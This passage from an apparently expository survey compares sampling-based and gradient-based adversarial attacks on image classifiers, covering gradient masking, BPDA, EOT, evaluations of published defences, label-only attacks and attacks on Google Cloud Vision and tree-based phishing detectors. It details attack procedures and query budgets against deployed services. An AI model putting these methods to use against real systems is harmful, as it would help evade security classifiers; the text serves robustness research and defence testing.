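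PAT has a clearer advantage under noise. At a noise scale of 0.2, 80.6% of the ResNet-18's correct predictions stayed correct after PAT training, compared with 77.0% after PGD training. Overall accuracy on noisy images was about 66% with PAT and 63% with PGD. PAT's weakness against PGD attacks may have more to do with how it limits perturbations than with sampling. It penalises the squared Euclidean length of a perturbation and sets no limit per pixel, while the PGD baseline trains with exactly the L-infinity limit used in the test. PAT also takes 100 gradient steps per training image, ten times as many as the baseline.

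### Sampling with a diffusion model

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik keep an adversarial example close to the original by replacing the Euclidean distance factor with a generative model fitted to the original image. The attack can then make large changes that still look natural. One version uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image through N denoising steps. Each step draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ.

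To sample from the adversarial distribution, the attack spreads the classifier's factor equally over the steps. At each step it predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the target-class loss for that prediction, and shifts the mean:

μ ← μ − (c/N) Σ ∇L

The noise remains the same. This requires the classifier's weights, but only for the gradient.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues removed that requirement in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026). They start from the same distribution but estimate the shift from the classifier's scores, using NES and five other query methods. The attack encodes a photograph in the compressed representation of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, reverses the last five denoising steps, and then denoises again. It alters the representation six times, once before the first denoising step and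 once after each of the five, with up to 120 queries each time, or 720 in total.

On 11 ImageNet classifiers, this lowered average accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1% with ZOsignSGD, a method similar to NES, and to 12.6% with NES itself. The best transfer attack left accuracy at 17.7%, and its images were less natural by a standard statistical measure. Square Attack needs far fewer queries than NES when it changes pixels directly, but its square patches have no obvious advantage in a compressed representation, and here it left accuracy at 24.1%.

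The average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks also fell from 83.2% to 9.6%. The attack does not limit how much any pixel can change, so this result does not contradict their robustness within a small perturbation budget, and the attack's success rates are not comparable with those of PGD.

The attack targets a distribution, as a sampler does, and needs only query access to the classifier, but it does not strictly draw samples. Chen and colleagues use deterministic denoising, so no step adds the noise that the formula requires. NES uses random directions only to estimate a gradient. Each search also stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the decoded image, regardless of the density at that point.

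### Whether the chains run long enough

PAT reports enough settings to check how closely its chain follows its stated distribution. The chain takes 100 steps of size 0.3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per pixel value. For this step size, the Langevin formula gives a standard deviation of 0.77 at T = 1, so the chain's actual temperature is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

If the loss is roughly linear near the image, each step also shrinks the distance from the chain's resting point by 18%, so the random start, an image of uniform noise, has no effect after 100 steps. The added noise settles at about 0.0014 per pixel value, or a third of the gap between adjacent levels on the 256-level scale. Repeated runs would therefore end at practically the same image.

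Adding more noise would not fix this, because the target distribution is unsuitable. At T = 1, PAT's distance factor is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel value, which is larger than the whole range from black to white. The method produces recognisable images only because it adds so little noise.

A low temperature also prevents a chain from moving between separate regions of errors. To leave a region, the chain must usually cross inputs with a higher E, and the chance of crossing falls roughly as exp(−ΔE/T), where ΔE is the height of the barrier. At PAT's temperature, even a barrier of 0.001 gives a factor of about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, so any variety in PAT's results would have to come from different starting points, as it does in PGD with random restarts.

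### What sampling adds to the gradient

Even a perfect sampler gains little where the boundary is flat. Suppose that half of its Gaussian samples cross the boundary and that the typical cosine between two perturbations is q. Each perturbation is about 1/√q times as long as the shortest successful one, which makes it 41% longer when q is 0.5 and twice as long when q is 0.25. The perturbations all share the same adversarial direction, and the rest of each is noise that an attacker could add to a PGD result without a sampler.

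A set of adversarial examples is usefully varied only if the examples lie in separate regions of the input space, for example regions with different wrong classes. Random restarts can reach these regions and run in parallel, whereas a single chain has to cross the barriers between them. A fair test would give both methods the same number of gradient evaluations and count the regions or wrong classes each finds. The HMCAM and DAA experiments mainly compare success rates instead.

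There is somewhat better evidence that these samplers help escape local maxima. HMCAM's second trajectory helped on VGG16, and DAA found some errors on MNIST that PGD missed even after 50 restarts. However, these gains came from restarted momentum and shared gradients, not from random moves at a chosen temperature. Mądry and colleagues found that 100,000 PGD restarts reached similar losses, which suggests that an attack often gains little by escaping a local maximum.

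Sampling accurately from a distribution matters more for estimating a failure probability, as Tit and colleagues do with gradient-guided simulations, than for attacking a network. An attack needs only one valid error, so it can succeed with a chain that would give a badly wrong estimate.

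## Tests on defended classifiers

On undefended classifiers, PGD fools almost every image and takes less computation than sampling attacks. A defence can reverse this advantage by masking the gradient, so that PGD fails and the network looks robust even though its adversarial examples remain. Sampling attacks don't use the gradient, so they can help show whether a defence has removed nearby errors or only hidden them.

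### How a defence hides its gradients

Suppose an attacker can change an input by a single number δ between −0.03 and 0.03. The true class scores 1 point higher than the strongest wrong class when δ is at most 0.02, and 1 point lower when δ is larger. An adversarial example exists within the allowed range, but the derivative at the clean input is zero, so PGD starting there does not move.

NES can still detect the drop if its noise is wide enough. With σ = 0.01, about 2.3% of draws exceed 0.02, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of 50 pairs contains such a draw. That pair gives a slope of −100, so the attacker increases δ and succeeds. With σ = 0.001, the drop is 20 standard deviations away, and NES fails as PGD does.

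A defence that removed the error would push the drop beyond 0.03. Flattening the loss up to 0.02 leaves the error where it was.

This example has only one dimension, which makes the drop easy to hit. If the loss around a CIFAR-10 image were flat all the way to a flat decision boundary, noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary would cross it only once in 67 million draws. Sampling would then be almost as useless as the gradient. Sampling works against many real defences because their loss is flat only on a very small scale.

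Thermometer encoding defends a classifier by replacing each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the code, so the code's derivative is zero nearly everywhere. But if an attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 0.01, about 300 of them cross a threshold, which changes their codes and the network's scores.

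*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. The gradient may be missing or wrong, as with thermometer encoding. It may be random, because the defence alters the input or the network differently on each run. Or it may vanish or explode during backpropagation through a very long computation.

### Attacking without the gradient

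Uesato and colleagues tested four defences that they suspected of hiding adversarial examples, and adversarial training, which they did not suspect. They first tried the kind of attack that each defence's designers had used, then a stronger one.

| Defence | Data and L-infinity budget | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
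| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Averaged gradients | 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

SPSA was necessary, or at least convenient, for attacking JPEG compression and PixelDefend. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes when backpropagated through that search. SPSA avoids both problems because it needs only the classifier's output scores.

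Gradient attacks broke the other two defences. The guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans an image before classification, had won a competition against more than 100 attacks that were not designed for it. Its designers' white-box test computed gradients through the classifier alone, without the denoiser. But the denoiser is differentiable and its gradients are usable, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through both networks together, and accuracy fell from 75% to zero.

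Testing a detector only against attacks that don't try to evade it can overstate its robustness. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on a generative model flagged 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples as improbable, while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. It flagged none of the PGD examples when the attack also maximised the probability the model assigned to the image.

Uesato and colleagues define a network's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its measured and true robustness. A stronger attack gives a lower limit for this gap, which is 65 percentage points for PixelDefend. The gap could be larger, since they tested only 100 images because SPSA was so slow on PixelDefend.

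SPSA used up to 100 steps of 8,192 samples each, or as many as 819,200 samples per image. It still did worse than PGD on the adversarially trained network, and fooled the network on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. The two attacks reached similar margins on most images. Uesato and colleagues took this as evidence, though far from conclusive, that PGD is close to the best possible attack on such networks.

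### Repairing the gradient

An attacker who has the weights can also replace the broken part of the gradient. Athalye and colleagues developed ways to do this and used them where needed in a study of nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed or suggested that their defences withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a proof.

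Many of the defences process the image with a function g before passing it to an ordinary classifier f. Since g is meant to remove only small perturbations, g(x) is close to x, and its derivative should be roughly that of a function that changes nothing. The attacker therefore runs the full defence forwards, but skips g on the way back:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It also works for functions that are not close to the identity, if the attacker can find a smooth substitute. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The substitute must be used only in the backward pass, because using it in the forward pass as well means optimising against a different network. Using it in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer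 encoding.

| Defence | Accuracy reported earlier | Accuracy after repairing the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. The partially broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce, and it kept 55% accuracy. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training. Standard adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The other form kept 15% at 0.015, close to what its designers had claimed.

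SPSA and BPDA reduce PixelDefend's accuracy to almost the same level, 10% and 9%, so both sampling and BPDA can get around a masked gradient. Sampling is more general because the attacker does not have to work out which part of the defense masks the gradient. BPDA takes more thought but can take far less computation.

Thermometer encoding also made adversarial training less effective. A network that used both kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The training had used a weak attack designed for the encoded inputs, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

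### One sampling attack against 13 defences

Li and colleagues tried to break 13 defences from 2018 and 2019 with NATTACK alone, without adapting it to each one. They used the budgets in the original papers. The table compares NATTACK with gradient attacks, mostly BPDA, and with two other sampling attacks. ZOO estimates derivatives for individual pixel values, while NES changes all the values at once. The figures are the shares of images initially classified correctly that each attack caused the classifier to get wrong.

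| Network | Gradient attack | ZOO | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 99.3% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Thermometer encoding | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 100% | 5.9% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | 100% | 38.3% | 66.5% | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 100% | 6.7% | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| Adv-GAN | 48.9% | 76.4% | 53.7% | 98.3% |
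| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 76.1% | 0% | 42.3% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial training of a Bayesian network | 48.3% | – | – | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 46.9% | 16.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |

NATTACK fooled six of the 13 defended networks on every image and five more on over 90% of images. Li and colleagues tested both NATTACK and the gradient attack on 12 of the defences. NATTACK did better on seven and worse on two, random resizing and the guided denoiser.

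The largest difference was on Adv-GAN, which trains the classifier together with a network that generates perturbations. The gradient attack fooled 48.9% of images. All three sampling attacks fooled more, and NATTACK fooled twice as many. The gradient attack's lower success rate was therefore due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the defence.

Repairing a gradient does not guarantee the strongest possible attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30%, and NATTACK, with a success rate of 91.2%, lowered it to about 8%.

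A network with standard adversarial training still classified about 45% of images correctly after NATTACK, down from 87.3% on clean images. NATTACK did one percentage point better than the gradient attack on this network, but the test used only 1,000 images, and Li and colleagues had adjusted NATTACK's settings for the images on which a first run had failed. Accuracy fell further with the Bayesian version of adversarial training, which uses random weights, from 79.7% to about 20%.

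The success of a sampling attack also depends heavily on its design. On thermometer encoding with adversarial training, NES fooled the network on 42.3% of images. Projecting samples onto the budget before querying the network raised this to 54.7%, NATTACK's conversion to pixel values raised it to 83.3%, and normalising the scores raised it to 90.9%. Testing with NES alone would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

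Gradient masking can still make an attack slower. NATTACK's success rate rose much more slowly under stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, than on an undefended network. On ImageNet, NATTACK took about 71 seconds per image and BPDA took 4. On CIFAR-10, both took about 30 seconds.

Li and colleagues also found that most adversarial examples for one defended network did not fool another. This helps explain why several of these defences had looked strong against transfer attacks.

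### Networks that average many predictions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights, and it averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution. In theory, in the ideal case of unlimited data and exact inference, the gradients of these networks average to zero, which would leave PGD with no gradient to follow.

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether Bayesian neural networks are robust to attacks that don't use gradients. They trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with five approximations of the posterior distribution over the weights, and attacked 500 test images per network. Their main sampling attack was a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the most successful perturbations.

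The most accurate approximation uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample weights instead of images. MNIST networks built this way kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. The cruder approximations gave much less protection against PGD, and accuracy fell to about 10% with the crudest. On Fashion MNIST, PGD was slightly more effective than the genetic algorithm against most of the networks that used these cruder approximations.

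This pattern fits masking, since PGD fails most where, in theory, the gradients should cancel. But PGD had only five steps and one start. Yuan and colleagues justify these limits by pointing out that every gradient must be averaged over many networks, so five steps take as much computation as a long attack on an ordinary network. Even so, five steps may be too few to cross the budget and adjust to a curved loss. The experiment proves that these networks have many adversarial examples that this version of PGD missed, but not how many a longer run would have found.

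### Budgets in the MNIST challenge

One result seems to favour sampling even on an adversarially trained network. In *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), researchers competed to attack such a network on 10,000 handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Roith and colleagues compared consensus-based optimisation (CBO), a sampling method, with several entries and concluded that it can beat gradient-based methods.

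| Attack | Robust accuracy | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 92.52% | 100 gradients |
| PGD, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 5,000 gradients |
| CBO | 88.53% | Up to 1,000,000 queries |
| Square Attack | 88.25% | Up to 1,000,000 queries |
| PGD with more varied starting points | 88.13% | Not listed |
| Guided Local Attack, the best white-box entry | 88.00% | Not listed |

If each gradient counts as three forward passes, PGD with 50 restarts used the equivalent of 15,000 queries. CBO was allowed up to 67 times as many and beat PGD by 1.09 percentage points. The 50 restarts had already improved PGD by 2.9 points, so more restarts might have closed some of the gap. With a different method of choosing starting points, PGD outperformed both CBO and Square Attack.

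The 89.62% entry was also a reference result from the organisers, who seeded the leaderboard with standard attacks. Roith and colleagues point out that CBO beat the winning closed-box attack as well, which left the network with 92.76% accuracy. But the organisers kept the network's weights secret in that part of the challenge, and competitors had to submit transfer attacks without querying it.

CBO's result shows that sampling can find errors that 50 runs of PGD miss. But the best white-box attack found 53 more errors per 10,000 images than CBO did, so the result does not show that sampling is better than the gradient on this network.

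### AutoAttack and recent gradient attacks

Many testers now use AutoAttack, which combines gradient attacks with Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Square Attack is included because zero or misleading gradients do not affect it, so it can catch cases where the gradient attacks fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The gradient attacks in AutoAttack also deal with one simple kind of masking themselves. If a defender multiplies all of a network's scores by 100, the labels stay the same, but a lead of 2 points becomes 200. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of the wrong classes then round to zero, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack therefore also uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

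DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the ratio stays the same. A sampling attack that has access to only the rounded probabilities would then fail, because they would not change from one sample to the next.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) made AutoAttack the standard test in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defended classifiers. Researchers have recently made substantial gains on such classifiers with better gradient attacks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) compared several versions of Auto-PGD (APGD) on strong adversarially trained networks in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their own version starts with other losses, then switches to DLR. The targeted version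 repeats the attack for several wrong classes. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Data and network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | New version | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 70.74% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 42.88% | 42.70% |
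| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

A better choice of loss and target lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The new version achieves most of this reduction in about the same time as ordinary APGD. It took 275 seconds on the first network, while the targeted attack took 1,938. A CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench had 91.58% clean accuracy, which the gradient attacks together reduced to about 65.75%.

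Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not include Square Attack, so their results do not show how many further errors it would find. The closest direct measurement is from 2018, when adding SPSA to PGD caused an older, weaker network to misclassify an additional 0.2% of images. This suggests that on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, sampling finds far fewer additional errors than a better gradient attack does.

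Liu and colleagues provide more evidence that the choice of gradient attack matters. Their attack, SDM, first lowers the probability of the true class and then raises that of the strongest wrong class. The next table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after standard adversarial training and three later variants.

| Training method | PGD | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.45% | 42.72% | 41.21% |
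| MART | 51.53% | 50.63% | 45.57% |
| HAT | 53.09% | 52.34% | 47.08% |
| LOAT | 54.90% | 54.04% | 48.96% |

MART appears to be 8 percentage points better than standard adversarial training under PGD but only about 4 points better under SDM, so part of its apparent robustness came from the loss used in PGD. However, SDM may be less useful than its lead over APGD suggests to a tester who already uses the full AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues say that SDM is about as strong as AutoAttack and that combining the two finds more errors.

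### Randomized defences

Some defences add noise or random transformations each time they classify an image. A gradient from a single run may suit only that run's noise. The attacker cannot choose the noise in advance, but can look for one perturbation δ that works on average:

maximise E[L(f(x + δ, ξ), y)] over all δ within the budget

where ξ is the defence's own randomness. The attacker estimates the gradient by averaging over K random runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT uses sampling, but the samples come from the defence's noise, and the gradient still provides the direction.

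The designers of random resizing and padding thought it was computationally impossible to attack many random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to reduce the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, counting an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in ten out of ten trials. Against stochastic activation pruning, ten samples per step were enough to reduce accuracy to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

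Randomness is a greater problem for attacks that compare scores. If the defence's noise changes each score by a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope that NES measures from one pair of queries has a random error of

0.1 / (√2 σ)

With σ = 0.001, the error in the estimated slope is about 71, while the true slope along a random direction is typically 25 if the gradient has length 25. With σ = 0.05, the error is only 1.4. This may help to explain why NATTACK, which uses wide noise, fooled a classifier defended by random resizing on 96.5% of images, while NES fooled it on 45.9%. The gradient attack fooled it on 100%.

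*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a defence designed to make this averaging harder. The method starts with an adversarially trained network, freezes its weights, and adds small trainable units that increase the number of parameters by about 6%. It trains these units with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 on the input. When classifying an image, the defence adds fresh noise and then smooths the image 50 times.

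On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under Ye and colleagues' version of AutoAttack from 46.99% to 76.11%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 82.3%. They found that before smoothing, gradients from different noise draws are nearly perpendicular, so a perturbation that works against one draw may have little effect on another.

This also makes the average gradient expensive to estimate. If individual gradients have equal length and a typical cosine of q between them, the cosine between an average of K gradients and the true average is

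√(Kq / (Kq + 1 − q))

For q = 0.01, it is 0.20 with four samples, 0.71 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000. An attack also averages over its steps, so it can succeed with fewer samples per step than these figures suggest. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the unsmoothed version lost accuracy as the number of samples rose, while the smoothed version retained more of its accuracy over the range tested.

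The 76.11% is best treated as provisional, because the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks used only two untargeted versions of APGD and left out the usual targeted attacks and Square Attack. The original network faced a targeted attack, so the two scores behind the 29-point gain come from partly different tests. Ye and colleagues did run separate black-box attacks, and report that robustness stayed high.

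The results of an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5 may also indicate masking. The attack lowered the original network's accuracy from 82.19% to 58.18%, but the defended network's only from 82.31% to 82.22%, possibly because it failed to find a useful direction. Removing the noise from the unsmoothed version also cut its accuracy under attack from 69.99% to 37.38%, below that of the original network. The gain therefore depends on the noise, and the trained units have not removed misclassified inputs near the correctly classified ones from the network itself.

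That could still be real protection, because the attacker cannot control the noise, but noise of this size guarantees little. A perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel value has a Euclidean length of 1.74, or 17 times σ. If the errors fill a half-space, noise around the clean image could cause an error only once in 10⁶⁷ draws, even when half of the draws around the altered image do. The most informative further tests would use many more noise samples per gradient, targeted losses and a BPDA substitute for the 50 smoothing steps.

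### When two attacks disagree, and when they agree

An attacker who has the weights can also run any sampling attack, so if a sampling attack beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack was not the best one available. Athalye and colleagues treat this result as a warning sign of gradient masking. Even transfer attacks can reveal masking. One lowered the accuracy of a classifier defended with thermometer encoding and adversarial training to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.

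FGSM should not beat an attack with many steps, and 100,000 random draws should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. A larger perturbation budget should make an attack more successful, and with no limit on the perturbation, any attack should succeed on every image.

These signs can have causes other than masking. On the MNIST challenge, the gradient attack used much less computation, and against MART it used an unsuitable loss. A tester can separate these causes from masking by giving both attacks equal computation, adding steps and restarts, and trying a margin-based loss. If sampling still does better, the next step is to find the part of the defence that breaks the gradient and replace it using BPDA or average over it using EOT.

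Agreement between gradient-based and sampling-based attacks is weak evidence that they have measured a network's robustness correctly. An ordinary gradient attack on thermometer encoding gets a derivative of zero, and ZOO fooled the network on none of the images. Both results suggest perfect robustness, yet BPDA and NATTACK fooled the network on every image. ZOO works well on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so testing it there first would not have revealed that it fails on thermometer encoding. ZOO and PGD also performed about equally on the Bayesian networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but the genetic algorithm then found many more errors.

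A sampling-based attack can share a weakness with a gradient-based attack even though it doesn't compute derivatives. ZOO estimates the same local slope that a gradient-based attack computes, so it fails in the same flat regions. Sampling more widely avoids some of these failures, but in thousands of dimensions the attack still needs changes in the score to guide it to a misclassified input. Zimmermann and colleagues' test builds a known adversarial example into a network and checks whether the attack finds it. This can expose failures that a comparison between two weak attacks would miss.

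Agreement between attacks is more convincing for networks with standard adversarial training, because the attacks are strong and differ in more ways. The CIFAR-10 networks of 2018 kept 47% accuracy under PGD, 51% under SPSA and about 45% under NATTACK. Newer gradient attacks find a few more errors on such networks, so even the lowest figure is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

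## Attacks under the access limits of deployed systems

A company that offers a classifier over the internet usually keeps the weights secret. An attacker cannot run PGD on that classifier and can get gradients only from a substitute network. The attacker can still run sampling attacks on the classifier directly, but the number of queries they need depends on whether the service returns all the class scores, a few of them or only a label.

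### Finding the boundary from labels

Labels alone don't show how close a correctly classified image is to being misclassified, so label-only attacks start from an already misclassified image and follow the decision boundary towards the original.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from random pixels or, in a targeted attack, from a photograph of the target class. In each round, it first takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image the same. If the classifier still gets the image wrong, the attack takes a short step towards the original. It undoes any step that restores the correct label. It adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them leave the image misclassified, the rate expected along a nearly flat boundary.

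The Boundary Attack learns almost nothing from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those labels too. Their attack, HopSkipJump, repeats three steps:

1. Search by repeated halving along the line from the misclassified image to the original, until reaching a point x on the boundary.
2. Query B small random changes around x and compute ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b. Each u_b is a random direction of length 1, and φ is +1 if the classifier is wrong and −1 if it is right.
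3. Move from x in the direction of ĝ, further into the region of errors.

The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows one round. Suppose the attack starts with changes of (0.30, −0.10), which cause an error. The search ends on the boundary at (0.105, −0.035), at a distance of 0.110 from the clean image. The attack then tries three directions with δ = 0.01:

| Direction | Classifier | Contribution to ĝ |
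|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | Wrong | (0.96, 0.28) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | Right | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | Right | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The average is (0.39, 0.56). A step of length 0.110 in that direction leads to (0.167, 0.056), and a second search ends at (0.069, 0.023). The distance is now 0.073, and the nearest error is 0.071 away.

The labels around x are informative only if x is very close to the boundary. A random step of length δ typically moves the image only δ/√d towards or away from a flat boundary, so from further away almost every label would be the same. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers with random answers, lists settings that stop the search within δ/√d of the boundary. Each search takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image.

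Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, their procedure converges to a point where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. This point may be only a local minimum of the perturbation's size. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image ended at two different minima, though both were at similar distances from the image.

### The cost of having only labels

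Labels are surprisingly good for estimating a direction. At a flat boundary, the cosine between ĝ and the true gradient is about

√(B / (B + πd/2))

For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 queries, this is 0.14, compared with 0.13 for NES with paired queries. A label-only attack needs more queries mainly because it starts far away and has to return to the boundary before each estimate.

On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge over 20 images. Brendel and colleagues compared it with two gradient attacks that also look for the smallest change that fools the model. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool took 7 forward and 37 backward. If a backward pass counts as two queries, the Boundary Attack used 25 times as much computation as Carlini-Wagner and about 15,000 times as much as DeepFool. The results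 were similar in quality, with the Boundary Attack's median perturbation about a third shorter than Carlini-Wagner's and 15% longer than DeepFool's.

An attacker who only needs an inconspicuous change can stop much earlier. HopSkipJump also needs far fewer queries. The number of samples it uses per round grows with the square root of the round number, so if the first round uses 100, 20 rounds on an ImageNet image take about 6,700 queries. *ADBA* (2024), a label-only attack that compares pairs of search directions, outperformed four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet networks. Attacks that use scores still need far fewer queries. Square Attack averaged 73 on a ResNet-50, although its task was easier because it only had to find an error within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

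The number of queries an attack needs matters when a service limits or charges for queries. In 2019, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attack that needs 6,700 queries takes less than four minutes, and one that needs 1.2 million takes about 11 hours.

Label-only attacks have an advantage against defences that mask gradients. Defensive distillation masks them by training a network in a way that greatly enlarges its scores. FGSM failed on distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded with perturbations 8% longer than on undistilled networks for MNIST and 52% longer for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. The CIFAR-10 result is still consistent with a modest real gain.

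The attack also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai on several images, using only the top label. One model identifies brand names and the other identifies celebrities. Both were harder to fool than ImageNet networks. Typical pixel changes were mostly 100 to 300 times as large, and some were slightly visible.

### Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues carried out the first targeted attack on a commercial image classifier, the Google Cloud Vision service. For each image, the service returned a varying number of labels with scores. These scores were neither probabilities nor raw class scores, and the full list of possible labels was unknown.

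In an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle, the researchers used NES to lower the highest score of any gun-related label, and succeeded with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. In the targeted attack, they wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers as "dog". This was harder because "dog" was not on the service's list of labels for that photograph, so there was no score to raise. They therefore started with a photograph of a dog and moved it towards the skiers in stages, using NES to raise the "dog" score and keep the label on the list. The final image looked like the skiers, and the service labelled it as a dog.

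These examples prove that the attacks were possible but do not give a success rate. To measure how often such attacks succeed and how many queries they need, Ilyas and colleagues simulated similar conditions on an Inception-v3 network, letting the attacker see only the ten highest of its 1,000 class probabilities. Targeted attacks succeeded on 95.5% of images and averaged 104,342 queries. With all the probabilities visible, they succeeded on 99.2% and averaged 24,780 queries, so hiding most of the scores made the attack take about four times as many queries. Perturbations that also still worked after rotations of up to 30 degrees took 3.78 million queries each.

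The published version of the study, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), defined three settings that later researchers adopted: a limited number of queries, partial scores, and labels only. Its query counts are now out of date, since the full-score attack on Inception-v3 took less than half as many queries in later experiments by Roith and colleagues.

### Transfer from substitute networks

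A transfer attack, which runs a gradient attack on a substitute network, can fool a closed system with few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 substitute networks against Google Cloud Vision, with an L-infinity budget of 12/255. It fooled the service on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image.

That success rate is for an untargeted attack and uses a lenient definition of success. Any change in the top label counted, even to a label with nearly the same meaning, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had to suppress every gun-related label.

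Transfer works less well when the substitute differs from the target. In the HMCAM experiments, PGD's success rate fell by 40 percentage points after transfer. Defenders can also counter transfer by training a network on adversarial examples from several other networks. Brendel and colleagues report that this defense worked against nearly all attacks in a 2017 competition, but it does not stop attacks that query the network directly.

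### Classifiers without a useful gradient

Many security products use decision trees, which have no useful gradient even if the attacker has full access. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a web address is longer than 60 characters. Its score is constant until a feature crosses one of these thresholds. For an address of 50 characters, changing the length to 50.1 has no effect, so a finite difference gives a slope of zero, even though adding 20 characters might change the score.

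Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this on four security datasets, one of phishing addresses and three of network traffic. They attacked random forests, which average many trees, and XGBoost models, which add up small corrections from many trees. They used ZOO, which relies on finite differences, as well as Square Attack and HopSkipJump. The table shows accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

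| Data and model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
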